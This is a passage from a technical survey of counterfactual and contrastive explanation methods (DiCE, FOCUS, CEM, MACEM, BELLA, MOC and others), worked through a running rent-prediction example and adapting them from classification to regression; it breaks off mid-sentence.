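Mothilal and colleagues built diversity into the objective. Their method, DiCE (Diverse Counterfactual Explanations), searches for k counterfactuals c₁, …, c_k together and minimises

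average prediction loss + λ₁ × average distance from the case − λ₂ × det(K).

K is a k × k matrix whose entry for each pair of counterfactuals is 1/(1 + the distance between them), and det(K) is its determinant. For two counterfactuals, the determinant is 1 − 1/(1 + distance)², which is zero if they are identical and approaches 1 as they move apart. Flats of 55 and 55.1 m² at the original location are 0.01 spreads apart and have a determinant of 0.02. The flat with 5 m² more and the one 1.2 km closer in are 1.1 spreads apart and have a determinant of 0.77. The determinant is differentiable, so ADAM can minimise the whole expression. Changing one counterfactual affects the best position for the others.

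DiCE also replaces the squared miss with a hinge loss, which falls to zero once the score is safely past the threshold. For a classifier with a score between 0 and 1, a squared penalty with target 1 keeps pushing the score up after the label has flipped, so the input moves farther than necessary. Mothilal and colleagues assume a differentiable model with a binary output, so their published objective does not cover regression. However, only the loss needs to change, and the distance and diversity terms can stay the same. For an owner who wants a prediction of at least 660, max(0, 660 − f(x′)) can replace the hinge loss.

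Mothilal and colleagues tested DiCE on a neural network, using 500 cases from each of four datasets about income, credit, loans and bail. Nearly all of its counterfactuals were valid and distinct, whether they asked for one or ten. Random restarts did as well on the loan data, but on the bail data, which had only one continuous feature, most of the ten counterfactuals from restarts were duplicates or invalid. The more varied counterfactuals made larger changes to the case.

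Some of those changes were unnecessary, so Mothilal and colleagues added a clean-up step. It takes the features that changed only slightly and restores their original values one at a time, for as long as the counterfactual stays valid. This step needs only the model's predictions, so an explainer could apply it to the output of any search. The DiCE software also has modes that run the whole search by querying the model, without gradients. Researchers still start from the 2019 formulation, as in *Diversified and Perceptible Counterfactual Examples Leveraging Expert Knowledge* (2026).

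### Models whose gradient is zero

The tree-based rent model from the previous section predicts 600 for flats under 55 m², 648 from 55 m² up to 90 m², and 700 from 90 m² upwards. Suppose the owner of a 50 m² flat wants to know what would raise the prediction to 700. Making the flat slightly larger leaves the prediction at 600, so its gradient is zero and the penalty for missing 700 gives the search no direction, however large its weight λ is.

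Restarting does not help either. From a random start at 95 m², the predicted rent is already 700, so only the distance term moves the search, back towards 50 m². The gradient does not change at 90 m², where the predicted rent drops, so the search continues past it and ends at the original flat. An explainer who recorded every flat tried could pick out the smallest one with a predicted rent of 700, but only by comparing predictions, without any help from the gradient.

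The gradient does not exist at exactly 55 and 90 m², but this does not help the search. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* proves that a gradient explanation of a decision tree is uninformative. If a tree has a threshold exactly at the case, a slight shift of that threshold can make the gradient there zero without changing any of the tree's predictions on a finite sample of other inputs. Learning that the gradient is zero therefore rules out nothing about the tree's predictions on that sample.

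This is a serious gap for regression on tabular data. *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (Khouna, Emine and colleagues, 2026) still counts tree ensembles, which combine many decision trees, among the strongest predictors for such data.

*FOCUS* (Lucic, Haned and colleagues, 2019) gives trees an artificial gradient by replacing each yes-or-no split with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises smoothly from 0 to 1 around the threshold. The search uses the gradient of the smoothed trees, then checks with the original trees whether the prediction has changed.

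Choosing the steepness of the curve means trading accuracy against a usable gradient. With a gentle sigmoid (steepness 0.2 per square metre), the smoothed rent model has a usable gradient of about 1.9 per square metre at 50 m², but it predicts 613 there instead of 600. With a steepness of 2, the prediction is right to within a cent, but the gradient shrinks to less than half a cent per square metre, which gives the search almost as little guidance as it had before smoothing.

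Lucic and colleagues found valid counterfactuals for every case in all 42 experimental settings. However, they chose the steepness and other parameters separately for each setting, partly on the criterion that every case should get a valid counterfactual. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada later reported in *Very fast, approximate counterfactual explanations for decision forests* (2023) that this approach was slow on large forests and often found no valid answer as the number of trees or features grew. FOCUS is a method for classifiers. One of its four datasets contains wine ratings from 0 to 10, which Lucic and colleagues turned into labels by calling wines rated 7 or higher high quality.

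Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada use the forest's steps directly instead of a gradient. Each tree divides the inputs into boxes with a constant output, and the overlaps between the trees' boxes form smaller boxes on which the whole forest is constant. The input nearest to the case is easy to find within a box, because any feature already inside the box's limits stays as it is and any other moves to the nearer limit. For the tree-based rent model, the nearest flat in the box with a predicted rent of 700 has an area of 90 m². Searching every box is difficult because there are so many, over a million with only a handful of trees in their experiments. They therefore search only the boxes that contain at least one real record, which took less than a second for ordinary forests and also makes the counterfactual more plausible. They formulate the method for both classification and regression, with an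 interval as the target for regression.

The shortcut can miss the nearest counterfactual if that counterfactual lies in a box without any records. Khouna and colleagues pass all the split thresholds to a solver that can prove it has found the nearest one, and they report that approximate methods can return changes more than ten times larger than necessary. Their formulation is for classifiers. In a regression forest, a bound on the average of the trees' outputs would replace the condition that one class must outscore the others. All three methods for trees work without a gradient from the original model, but each needs access to the trees' structure, so none can be used on a forest that is available only through a prediction interface.

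## Contrastive explanations built on classes

Idé and colleagues cited two methods when they ruled out contrastive and counterfactual explanation. The Wachter method handles numbers as well as labels, but the Contrastive Explanations Method (CEM) depends much more heavily on classes. Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018) introduced CEM in *Explanations based on the Missing*, for classifiers such as neural networks.

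A CEM explanation has two parts, pertinent positives and pertinent negatives, whose names come from medicine and criminology. For example, a doctor might diagnose flu rather pneumonia in a patient who has a cough, a cold and a fever, but no chills or phlegm. The cough, cold and fever are pertinent positives. They would also fit pneumonia, so the diagnosis depends on the absence of chills and phlegm too, which are pertinent negatives. For a classifier, the pertinent positive is the minimum that must be present in the input for it to predict the class, and the pertinent negative is the minimum addition that would change the prediction.

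A pertinent negative is a kind of counterfactual explanation. *Efficient computation of contrastive explanations* (Artelt and Hammer, 2020) rewrites the search for one as an ordinary counterfactual search with a requested class. Unlike that search, CEM allows only additions to the input and accepts whichever other class is nearest. A pertinent positive is not a counterfactual, because the output stays the same.

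### The two searches

Write x for the case, t for the class the model gives it, sᵢ for the model's score for class i, and δ for what the search adds. For the pertinent negative, CEM minimises

c · max( s_t(x+δ) − max_{i≠t} sᵢ(x+δ), −κ ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ‖x+δ − AE(x+δ)‖₂².

The first term is a hinge loss on the class scores. If the model gives an image a score of 8 for the digit 3 and 6 for the digit 5, with every other digit lower, the difference is 2. Adding the right pixels reduces this difference, and the term falls with it until the 5 leads by κ, a margin the user sets.

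The next two terms keep the change small by penalising the sum of the absolute changes, ‖δ‖₁, and the sum of their squares, ‖δ‖₂². AE in the last term is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an input and then reconstructs it. An autoencoder trained on real digits reconstructs realistic images well and unrealistic ones badly, so a large reconstruction error suggests an implausible result. The weights c, β and γ set the relative importance of the terms, and γ is zero when no good autoencoder is available.

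For the pertinent positive, δ is the part of the input that the search keeps, and the model sees δ alone:

c · max( max_{i≠t} sᵢ(δ) − s_t(δ), −κ ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ‖δ − AE(δ)‖₂².

The two scores have swapped places, so the loss now falls as the original class's score rises relative to the highest score among the other classes. The penalties apply to the part of the input that remains and push as much of it as possible to zero.

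CEM solves both problems with FISTA, a standard algorithm for objectives with an absolute-value penalty. Each step moves δ down the gradient of the other terms. It then shrinks every feature towards zero by β, setting the smallest ones to exactly zero, and moves any value outside the allowed range to the nearest limit. Computing the gradient requires differentiating the class scores.

In their experiments, Dhurandhar and colleagues ran 1,000 steps for each of nine values of c. Software with access to the network's internals can compute the gradient for every pixel in one backward pass. With query access alone, measuring the gradient one pixel at a time would take about seven million queries to find a single pertinent negative for a 28 × 28 image. The objection that CEM needs access to the network's internals is therefore fair to the published method. *Model Agnostic Contrastive Explanations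 for Structured Data* (Dhurandhar, Pedapati and colleagues, 2019) introduces a successor, MACEM, which estimates the gradient from queries but also explains only classifiers.

### Digits, invoices and brain scans

The first test used handwritten digits and a network with 99.4 per cent accuracy. For one 3, the pertinent positive was a set of pixels that looked like a 3, and the pertinent negative was a short horizontal line at the top that would have made it a 5. The researchers judged the results by eye and preferred the explanations made with the autoencoder, which highlighted the same pixels as those made without it, plus others. For a 2, adding the autoencoder expanded the pertinent positive from a small part of the tail to a thicker tail and much of the curve, so what counts as "the least that must be present" depends on γ.

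The second test used a year of a large corporation's invoices, which an approval team had labelled low, medium or high risk. A network trained on them reached 91.6 per cent accuracy in cross-validation. Experts reviewed explanations for 45 invoices, 15 from each class, and judged whether the reasons suited the classification. They accepted 90.3 per cent of the pertinent positives and 94.7 per cent of the pertinent negatives.

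The experts accepted 86.6 per cent of the supporting features from LIME, which fits a simple model around the case, and 88.2 per cent from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output back through the network to score the inputs. The contrastive method's lead over LRP is about one invoice in 45. Neither LIME nor LRP produces pertinent negatives, so the 94.7 per cent acceptance rate for those has no comparison. The experts judged whether the reasons made sense to them, but the model may have reached a sensible classification for other reasons.

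One medium-risk invoice came from a registered vendor in a high-risk country and was for a commodity on a watch list. The pertinent positives were the registration and the commodity. The pertinent negative was an entry on a government list of forbidden parties, which would have made the invoice high risk. The invoice could also have moved towards low risk, but high risk was closer in the search. The three labels are ordered, but the loss ignores their order, so whether the explanation is about more risk or less depends on which class is nearest.

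The third test used brain scans of 147 people with autism and 146 without. Each scan gave a 200 × 200 table of correlations between activity in different brain regions. The researchers and domain experts examined ten cases, five from each predicted class. In four of the five people classified as autistic, the pertinent positives lay mostly in the visual network, and in all five the pertinent negatives mostly involved the default mode network, a set of regions active at rest. The pattern was reversed in the other five people. The researchers say this agrees with earlier findings on autism, and that LRP picked out the visual network in only two of the five. Ten people is a very small sample, and the classifier was right only 61 per cent of the time, so explanations of its predictions are weak evidence about autism.

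On all three datasets, every pertinent positive kept the class and every pertinent negative changed it. The search keeps only candidates that meet the class condition, so this result shows that it always found one, but not that it found the smallest one.

### Where the method depends on classes

Idé and colleagues describe contrastive explanation as a search for a change that makes a different class more probable than the original one. The hinge loss likewise compares classes, subtracting one class score from another. The rent model returns a single number, 600, so there is no second score to subtract.

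The loss also assumes that many inputs share the same output, which is generally not true in regression. A search can delete pixels from an image of a 3 and stay in the class, because many different images are 3s, but almost any deletion changes a predicted rent. Requiring the rent to stay at exactly 600 is too strict to be useful, and requiring it to stay roughly 600 needs a tolerance that nothing in the model determines. Letzgus and colleagues advise against applying explanation methods for classification to regression unaltered, partly because many of them assume a reference value of zero.

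The IBM researchers avoided the problem when they had a numeric target. One of the five datasets in the MACEM paper contains ratings of how pleasant molecules smell on a 100-point scale. The researchers labeled molecules rated above 50 as pleasant and explained the resulting classifier.

The other terms carry over to regression because they depend only on the input. Likelihood compensation, which Idé and colleagues designed for regression, has the same two penalties on the size of the change. Its objective differs from CEM's mainly in the first term, which uses the squared difference between a prediction and an observed value instead of the class loss, although Idé and colleagues call the objective "very different" from those of the earlier methods.

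### What counts as absent

Anyone repairing the loss first has to decide what counts as a missing feature. CEM uses zero, which works for handwritten digits because zero is the black background. For colour images, Dhurandhar and colleagues suggested the median or most common pixel value.

In the rent model, zero kilometres is the best location in the city. A flat of 33.3 m² at 0 km also has a predicted rent of 600, because the effects of the smaller area and the better location cancel out. The literal pertinent positive would then be that the rent is 600 because the flat has 33.3 m² of floor and no distance. The meaning of zero also depends on the unit. In a model of a building's energy use, removing the outdoor temperature would set it to 0 °C or −18 °C, depending on whether the sensor reports Celsius or Fahrenheit.

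The MACEM paper calls the zero assumption potentially unrealistic and replaces it with base values, each feature's least interesting value. Ideally the user supplies them. Otherwise, Dhurandhar and colleagues use the median for numeric features and the most common value for categorical ones, because they consider rare values more informative. For example, most people in a set of health records do not have cancer, so having it stands out.

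When base values represent ordinary feature values, a pertinent positive moves features towards them and a pertinent negative moves features away from them. For one rejected loan application, the pertinent positive showed that the model would still have rejected an applicant with less credit card debt and no need for a co-applicant. The pertinent negative showed that the model would have accepted an applicant with more money in the current account, a lower instalment rate and no dependants.

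Medians, unlike zero, must be computed from data. The documentation of Alibi, a software library that includes CEM, says that domain knowledge matters for most applications and calls it naive to take the median or mean from training data. The building manager could still compute medians from the month of records.

Base values can also produce an empty pertinent positive. If the model puts an input with every feature at its base value in the same class as the case being explained, the search can remove every feature. When this happens, Artelt and Hammer suggest reporting only the pertinent negative or forcing some features to keep their values.

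### A tolerance for the pertinent positive

The obvious fix is to count a rent as the same if it differs from 600 by no more than a set tolerance. The hinge loss becomes max(|f(x′) − 600| − tolerance, 0), where x′ is the flat with some features reset to their base values. Suppose the median flat has 60 m² and is 5 km from the centre, and each feature either keeps its value or is reset to the median.

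| Features kept | Area | Distance | Predicted rent | Difference from 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 50 m² | 4 km | 600 | 0 |
| Area | 50 m² | 5 km | 550 | −50 |
| Distance | 60 m² | 4 km | 720 | +120 |
| Neither | 60 m² | 5 km | 670 | +70 |

With a tolerance of 40, the pertinent positive contains both features. With 60 it contains only the area, and with 80 it is empty. An explainer who has records of actual rents could set the tolerance to the model's usual error, which would at least give the choice some basis. With two features, the explainer can also easily show the owner the whole table, but the number of rows doubles with each added feature.

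The published method also allows features to change only partway. A flat of 54.2 m² at 5 km has a predicted rent of exactly 600, so distance can be left out of the explanation at any tolerance, again because two changes cancel.

Related methods avoid this by requiring a stronger condition. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) looks for the smallest set of features whose values guarantee the prediction, however the other features vary within an allowed range. For classification, the predicted class must stay ahead of every other class, and for regression, the output must stay within a tolerance.

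If area may vary by 10 m² and distance by 2 km, an unfixed distance can change the rent by 100 and an unfixed area by 120. With a tolerance of 60, both features must therefore be fixed. With a tolerance of 100 or more, fixing only the area is enough. This method no longer needs a base value, but someone has to choose the range, and that choice can change the size of the explanation. In *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026), the average explanation for a classifier trained on credit data grew from 1.8 to 3.8 features when the allowed range became five times as wide.

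Amoukou and Brunel (2021), in *Consistent Sufficient Explanations and Minimal Local Rules*, replace the guarantee with a probability. A set of features is sufficient if, among inputs with the same values for those features, the output stays close to the original with probability at least π. They estimate this probability from data with a random forest. If the distances of 50 m² flats are normally distributed with a mean of 5 km and a standard deviation of 2 km, only about 40 per cent of these flats have predicted rents within 60 of 600, so area alone is not sufficient at π = 0.9. This version needs no base value or range, but it requires representative data and a choice of π and the tolerance.

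### A target interval for the pertinent negative

For the pertinent negative, the owner can ask for a rent of at least 700, and max(700 − f(x+δ), 0) can replace the hinge loss, as it could for DiCE. The margin κ is no longer needed, because a margin of 20 would be the same as a target of 720. The choice of interval is as arbitrary here as in any other counterfactual search.

A pertinent negative may only add to the input, so the answer also depends on which feature values count as absent. If zero means absent, the flat can gain area or distance, and only more area raises the rent, so the answer is 58.3 m². If the median flat is the base, features may only move away from 60 m² and 5 km. Increasing the area from 50 m² to 58.3 m² would move it towards the median, so the answer is instead the same 50 m² flat at 2 km. An ordinary counterfactual search could return either answer.

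Using one interval for both parts would be closer to the original method, in which every input either keeps its class or leaves it. With a tolerance of 60, the pertinent negative is the smallest allowed change that moves the predicted rent outside the range 540 to 660. This change is adding 5 m² if the base is zero, which raises the rent, but removing 5 m² if the base is the median flat, which lowers it. The owner can ensure that the change raises the rent by keeping the separate target of 700, but a flat with a predicted rent of 680 then counts as neither the same nor different.

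## Replacing the missing gradient with queries

A gradient search needs access to the model's internals only to compute the gradient of its prediction. The distance penalties depend only on the input, so differentiating them doesn't require the model. Someone with query access can therefore run the same search with a gradient estimated from predictions, by changing features one at a time or all at once in random directions. They can also fit a simpler model to the predictions and explain that model instead.

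### One feature at a time

A finite difference is the change in a prediction divided by the change in a feature. The rent model predicts 600 for the 50 m² flat at 4 km. It predicts 612 for 51 m², a slope of 12 per square metre, and 550 at 5 km, a slope of −50 per kilometre. In general, the slope for feature i is

(f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x)) / h,

where eᵢ changes feature i by one unit and leaves the others alone, and h is the step size. With d features this takes d + 1 queries, one per feature plus one for the current input. The search repeats them at every iteration. For the building model and its 12 inputs, 100 iterations would take 1,300 queries.

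The rent model is linear, so these estimates are exact, and a search using them would visit the same flats as one using the real gradient. Most models are curved, so estimates for them are usually approximate. Berahas, Cao and colleagues (2019) find in *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization* that central differences, which query the model on both sides of the input, tend to be more accurate, but they require 2d queries per iteration.

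### How large a step to take

If the vendor's interface rounds every rent to the nearest 20, the estimated slope for area depends heavily on the step size, even though the true slope is still 12.

| Step | Rent before rounding | Rent returned | Estimated slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m² | 601.2 | 600 | 0 |
| 1 m² | 612 | 620 | 20 |
| 10 m² | 720 | 720 | 12 |

With a step of 0.1 m², the search would leave the area unchanged. For a flat of 50.8 m² the same step gives a slope of 200, because the rent before rounding goes from 609.6 to 610.8 and the interface returns 600 and then 620. Over many flats, about 6 per cent of the estimates would be 200 and the rest zero. They average 12, but no single one is anywhere near it. (The 10 m² step is exactly right only because it adds 120, a multiple of 20. A step of 8 m² would give 12.5.)

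Berahas and colleagues give a bound that covers this. For a single feature, the error in the slope is at most

Lh/2 + 2ε/h,

where ε is the largest error in any prediction and L is the fastest rate at which the slope itself changes. Rounding to the nearest 20 makes ε equal to 10. The linear rent model has L = 0, so only the second term remains, and the bound is 200, 20 and 2 for the three steps in the table. In a curved model the first term penalises large steps, and the best compromise is h = 2√(ε/L). If each extra square metre lowered the slope by 0.2, the best step would be about 14 m², and the estimate could still be off by 2.8. Someone who can only query the model will rarely know L. The rounding error is easier to find, since every output will be a multiple of 20.

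The same bound applies to models that are not smooth, such as tree ensembles, if ε is the gap between the model and a smooth approximation of it. The tree-based rent model jumps from 600 to 648 at 55 m² and to 700 at 90 m². At 50 m², a step of 1 m² gives a slope of zero, 5 m² gives 9.6, 10 m² gives 4.8 and 40 m² gives 2.5. The true slope there is zero, but a search needs the average rate over the step, which is what these values measure. A search for 700 with a step of 10 m² would still stall once it reached 55 m², because the model predicts 648 at both ends of the step for every starting size from 55 m² to just below 80 m².

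Some models also return slightly different predictions for the same input. If the predicted rents varied randomly with a standard deviation of 5, a 1 m² step would give slopes with a standard deviation of about 7, and a 10 m² step about 0.7. Averaging 100 repeats of each query would make the small step as accurate as the large one. Repeats don't help with rounding or trees, because the answer is the same every time. Estimating the slopes with several step sizes is a more general precaution. If the estimates differ widely, the cause is probably rounding, noise or a plateau.

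### Random directions and MACEM

MACEM, the query-only successor to CEM, changes all the features at once. It draws q random directions u₁, …, u_q, each of length 1, and estimates the gradient from the slope along each of them. The standard form of the estimate is

(d/q) × the sum over j of [(f(x + μuⱼ) − f(x)) / μ] · uⱼ,

where μ is the step size. The MACEM paper prints this with a second division by μ, as does an earlier version, Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Model Agnostic Contrastive Explanations for Machine Learning Classification Models*. That is almost certainly a slip. With μ = 0.01 it would make every estimate 100 times too long, though it would still point the same way. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *A Primer on Zeroth-Order Optimization in Signal Processing and Machine Learning*, divide only once, and Chen is an author of all three papers.

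In the rent model, the gradient is 120 for area and −100 for distance, with both features measured in typical spreads. The direction (0.6, 0.8) makes the flat larger and moves it farther out. These effects nearly cancel, leaving a slope of −8. Multiplying that slope by d = 2 and by the direction gives an estimate of (−9.6, −12.8), which is far from the true gradient, although following it would still raise the rent slightly. The direction (0.8, −0.6) has a slope of 156 and gives (249.6, −187.2). The average of the two estimates is (120, −100), which matches the gradient exactly because the two directions are at right angles. Random directions usually are not.

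Dhurandhar and colleagues bound the expected squared error by terms of the order of

((q + d)/q) ‖∇f(x)‖² + μ²L²d²,

where ‖∇f(x)‖ is the length of the true gradient. Shrinking μ reduces only the second term. The first comes from the randomness of the directions and, as written, never falls below the squared length of the gradient, however many directions the explainer uses. The bound given by Liu and colleagues is more encouraging, since its corresponding term falls in proportion to d/q.

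For a linear model, the expected squared error is exactly (d − 1)/q times the squared length of the gradient. With 20 features and 50 directions, the typical error after 51 queries is 62 per cent of the gradient's length. Changing one feature at a time would have given the exact answer after 21 queries. Berahas and colleagues find that for smooth functions with noise, too, random directions need at least as many samples as there are features to match the accuracy of finite differences. They therefore see no theoretical or practical advantage in using random directions in standard optimisation algorithms. With random directions, an iteration can use far fewer queries than there are features, but the search must then take smaller steps and more of them.

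Dhurandhar and colleagues tested MACEM on five datasets, two about credit and one each about astronomical objects, spinal conditions and the smell of molecules. They trained a decision tree and a forest of 100 trees on each. Every search ran for 100 iterations with 50 random directions per iteration, which took about 5,100 queries.

All of MACEM's pertinent negatives changed the class, and all its pertinent positives kept it. The researchers also built pertinent negatives from LIME by resetting the features it scored as supporting the class, and only 9 to 49 per cent of these changed the class. Like CEM, MACEM keeps only candidates that pass this test, so the large gap is unsurprising. The ranking of features is a fairer comparison. The researchers reset features, queried the model and ranked the features by the effect on its output. On the forests, MACEM's ranking agreed with this query-based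 ranking better than LIME's did in all ten comparisons, but the correlations ranged from 0.20 to 0.82.

Two experts also judged 50 explanations from each method for the decision trees, without knowing which method had produced them. The finance expert found 39 of MACEM's pertinent negatives reasonable, compared with 15 of LIME's, and the neuroscientist found 40 of MACEM's reasonable, compared with 18 of LIME's. The results were closer for pertinent positives. The finance expert found 41 of MACEM's and 34 of LIME's reasonable, and the neuroscientist found 43 and 34.

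The theory does not match these tests, because the error bound assumes that the gradient changes at a limited rate, which is not true of trees or forests. The 2018 version nevertheless offers the method for trees and forests "with theoretically bounded bias". A better justification is that the method estimates the gradient of a blurred model, whose output at each point is the original model's average over a ball of radius μ around that point. A blurred forest has slopes. FOCUS also gave trees slopes, by smoothing their splits, but here the explainer needs only queries.

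The blur has to be wide enough to reach the next split. A step of length μ in a random direction moves each of the d features by only about μ/√d, or about μ/70 for the 4,869 features of the smell dataset. Categorical features raise the same problem. MACEM places the categories between 0 and 1 according to how rare they are, and rounds to the nearest category before each query. For categories that occur 11, 6 and 1 times, the positions are 0, 0.5 and 1, so a small step from the most common category rounds back to it.

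Idé, Dhurandhar and colleagues wrote in 2021 that contrastive methods require white-box access, but Dhurandhar had already co-written MACEM, which does not require it and was public by December 2018. The title of the 2024 journal version by Dhurandhar, Pedapati and colleagues, *Model Agnostic Contrastive Explanations for Classification Models*, still restricts the method to classification. But the estimator doesn't depend on classes, because f can be any function that returns a number. An owner who wants a pertinent negative with a rent of at least 700 could even keep MACEM's loss unchanged and add a small wrapper around the rent model that returns f(x) − 700 as the score for "high" and 700 − f(x) as the score for "low".

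### Explaining a simpler model instead

A surrogate model is a simpler model that an explainer fits to the predictions of the original. LIME, the best-known method that uses one, queries the original model on random variations of the case and fits a linear model to the resulting predictions, giving more weight to variations closer to the case. With a linear surrogate, the explainer can find a counterfactual by solving one equation, without further queries.

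Dhurandhar and colleagues say that experts in finance, healthcare, manufacturing and utilities wanted methods that need only queries to the model, but were moving away from proxy models such as LIME because these did not meet their regulatory standards. They name neither the companies nor the standards, and they were proposing an alternative to LIME, so this is weak evidence about what regulators will accept.

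The worry behind it is reasonable, though. Suppose an explainer queries the tree-based rent model at 40, 50 and 60 m² and gets 600, 600 and 648. The best-fitting line is

616 + 2.4 × (area − 50),

which is never more than 16 away from the three predictions. According to this line, a rent of 700 requires 85 m². The model predicts 648 for that flat. The counterfactual is valid for the surrogate and invalid for the model, and the owner would be five square metres short.

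Finite differences are also slopes of a small linear model, so it may seem odd to trust them more. The difference is in how the search uses them. It estimates the slopes again at each new input and checks the final candidate by querying the model. A bad gradient estimate can slow the search down, make it fail or lead it to an unnecessarily distant answer, but it cannot make an invalid counterfactual pass the check. With a surrogate, the errors go straight into the explanation unless someone queries the model on the result. (Surrogates are less risky when they only guide a search, as a Gaussian process does in Bayesian optimisation and a local regression does in likelihood compensation.)

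Fidelity is the agreement between a surrogate and the original model. Altmeyer and colleagues object that a surrogate with 99 per cent fidelity still misleads in one prediction out of 100, whereas counterfactuals found on the model itself have full fidelity by construction. For a regression model, the size and location of the disagreements also matter. Location matters because a counterfactual usually lies some way from the original case and may fall outside the region where the explainer fitted the surrogate.

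A surrogate's good average fit near an input can hide a poor fit immediately around it. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, fitted surrogates to a two-feature classifier around each of 50 inputs near its decision boundary. The mean squared difference between the surrogate's and the classifier's probabilities was 0.054 over the whole neighbourhood but 0.109 in the area immediately around the input. Only about 4 per cent of random samples land in that inner area, so the larger error there hardly affects the overall average.

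Burger also checked whether the random variations were possible. With five numerical features from US census records, 73 per cent of the variations broke a physical constraint, such as by having a negative capital gain. Preserving the correlations between features made no difference. Many people in these records have neither capital gains nor capital losses, and adding symmetric noise to two zeros makes at least one value negative three times out of four. A surrogate fitted to such samples largely describes how the model treats people who could not exist. To address this problem, Burger had the sampler draw from nearby real records, but that requires data.

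White and d'Avila Garcez (2019), in *Measurable Counterfactual Local Explanations for Any Classifier*, measure a local surrogate's fidelity by comparing the counterfactuals it predicts with the true ones. Their system, CLEAR, finds the smallest changes that flip a classifier's label and uses them to test and improve a local regression. In five case studies, its regressions had over 40 per cent higher fidelity than LIME's on average. In the rent example, the measure would compare the surrogate's 85 m² with the true 90 m². The explainer must already have the true counterfactual to make this comparison, so the surrogate is then useful only for summarising how the features trade off around it.

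### BELLA, a surrogate for regression

*BELLA* (Radulovic, Bifet and Suchanek, 2023) presents a surrogate method designed specifically for regression. The method fits a linear model with few features to the records nearest to the case, then repeats this with larger and larger neighbourhoods, up to the whole table. It keeps the neighbourhood with the best score, using a score that rewards both accuracy and the number of records covered. The chosen neighbourhoods are large. They covered half the training records on average when the original model was a neural network.

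To answer "why 600 rather than 700?", BELLA takes the existing flats whose outputs are within 5 per cent of 700. For each one, it fits a local linear model and copies the existing flat's values for the features that model uses into the owner's flat. It returns the result that best combines a nearby existing flat with a small average change per feature.

Copying only some of the features can miss the target. Suppose an existing flat has 62 m² at 4.9 km and a predicted rent of 699. If the local linear model uses both features, the owner's flat takes both values and also gets 699. If the linear model has dropped distance, the owner's flat takes only the area and stays at 4 km, and the rent model predicts 744. Detecting the miss requires a query to the original model. When its output is not the desired one, Radulovic and colleagues suggest keeping more features.

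Their tests suggest such misses are common. On 12 datasets, they asked for outputs that differed from the original by 30 per cent of the output's range. The explanations typically missed the requested value by 14 per cent of the range for neural networks and 18 per cent for random forests, or about half the requested change. On data about the value of telephone customers, the typical miss was 30 dollars for the neural network and 321 dollars for the random forest.

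BELLA never queries the model. It explains the outputs in a table of inputs and outputs, whether they are a model's predictions or observed values such as house prices. The building manager has about 700 hourly records with meter readings. Using the readings as outputs would explain the building's consumption. To explain the model instead, the manager would first have to query it once for each record and use the predictions as outputs. That takes fewer queries than the 1,300 for a single finite-difference search, and the same table could be reused for every later question about that month. However, the counterfactuals would be limited by what happened in that month, because BELLA needs an existing record with an output near the target.

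### What Alibi offers

As of November 2026, the *Introduction* to Seldon's Alibi library listed four ways to find counterfactuals. All four can work from a prediction function alone, but the documentation lists them for classification only.

| Method in Alibi | Does the model have to be smooth? | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual instances (based on Wachter and colleagues) | yes | not needed |
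| Contrastive explanations (CEM) | yes | needed |
| Counterfactuals guided by prototypes | yes | needed |
| Counterfactuals with reinforcement learning | no | needed |

Seldon labels the first three "black-box (differentiable)". The software estimates the gradients, so the user does not have to supply them, but the model must still have useful gradients to estimate. Seldon warns that this estimation is slow. The prototype method can avoid it by moving towards typical members of the desired class without using the model's prediction, but it may then return an invalid counterfactual. The reinforcement-learning method trains a second model to propose counterfactuals and rewards it according to the original model's predictions, so it also works on decision trees and random forests, as Seldon emphasises in *Alibi Explain v0.6.1 Released*.

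Someone without training data is left with counterfactual instances. *Counterfactual Instances*, an older page in Alibi's documentation, explains that the user can set the step size for each feature separately, and uses 0.01 in its examples. If the explainer has scaled the features by their typical spreads, a step of 0.01 corresponds to 0.1 m² of floor area, the same step that gave a slope of zero for the rounded rents.

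The method also requires class probabilities, so the owner would need a wrapper that turns rents into numbers between 0 and 1, such as a sigmoid centred on 700. But if the sigmoid rises over only a few euros, its output is practically zero at both 600 and 620, so the wrapper flattens the slope that the queries were meant to recover.

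## Searching without gradients

A search can also work without slopes by trying a spread of inputs, comparing their predictions and using the comparison to decide what to try next. On the tree-based rent model, a search with finite differences stalls at 55 m², but a single query at 95 m² shows that a rent of 700 is possible. The search then only has to find a smaller flat for which the model still predicts 700. Evolutionary methods search by keeping a population of candidates and varying the best ones. Bayesian methods fit a statistical model to all the predictions so far and use it to choose the next query.

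### Four objectives at once

In 2020, the year before Idé and colleagues ruled out counterfactual methods, Susanne Dandl and three co-authors published MOC (multi-objective counterfactuals). This evolutionary method needs only predictions from the model, and it accepts regression models. Dandl, Hofheinz and colleagues (2025), in *counterfactuals*, describe an updated version for the programming language R. MOC gives each candidate four scores and tries to make all of them small:

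- Validity is the distance from the prediction to the target interval, and is zero inside it.
- Proximity is the average change per feature, with each numeric change divided by that feature's range in the data. Any change to a categorical feature counts as 1.
- Sparsity is the number of features that differ from the case.
- Plausibility is the distance, measured in the same way as proximity, from the candidate to the nearest real record.

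A gradient search adds such terms together, which requires choosing weights like λ beforehand. MOC keeps the four scores separate. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one, and MOC returns the candidates that no other dominates.

Suppose the owner asks for a rent of at least 700, and the flats in the records span a range of 100 m² in area and 10 km in distance. The two nearest real flats are one of 50 m² at 2 km and one of 62 m² at 4.9 km.

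| Candidate | Predicted rent | Validity | Proximity | Sparsity | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 58.3 m² at 4 km | 700 | 0 | 0.042 | 1 | 0.063 |
| 50 m² at 2 km | 700 | 0 | 0.100 | 1 | 0 |
| 55 m² at 3.2 km | 700 | 0 | 0.065 | 2 | 0.085 |
| 54 m² at 4 km | 648 | 52 | 0.020 | 1 | 0.085 |

MOC drops the third flat because the first dominates it. The second stays because it matches a real flat exactly. The fourth stays because it is the closest to the owner's flat, although its rent is only 648. The output is therefore a set of trade-offs, and some of the flats in it do not reach the target rent.

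The search runs as follows, with the R package's default settings:

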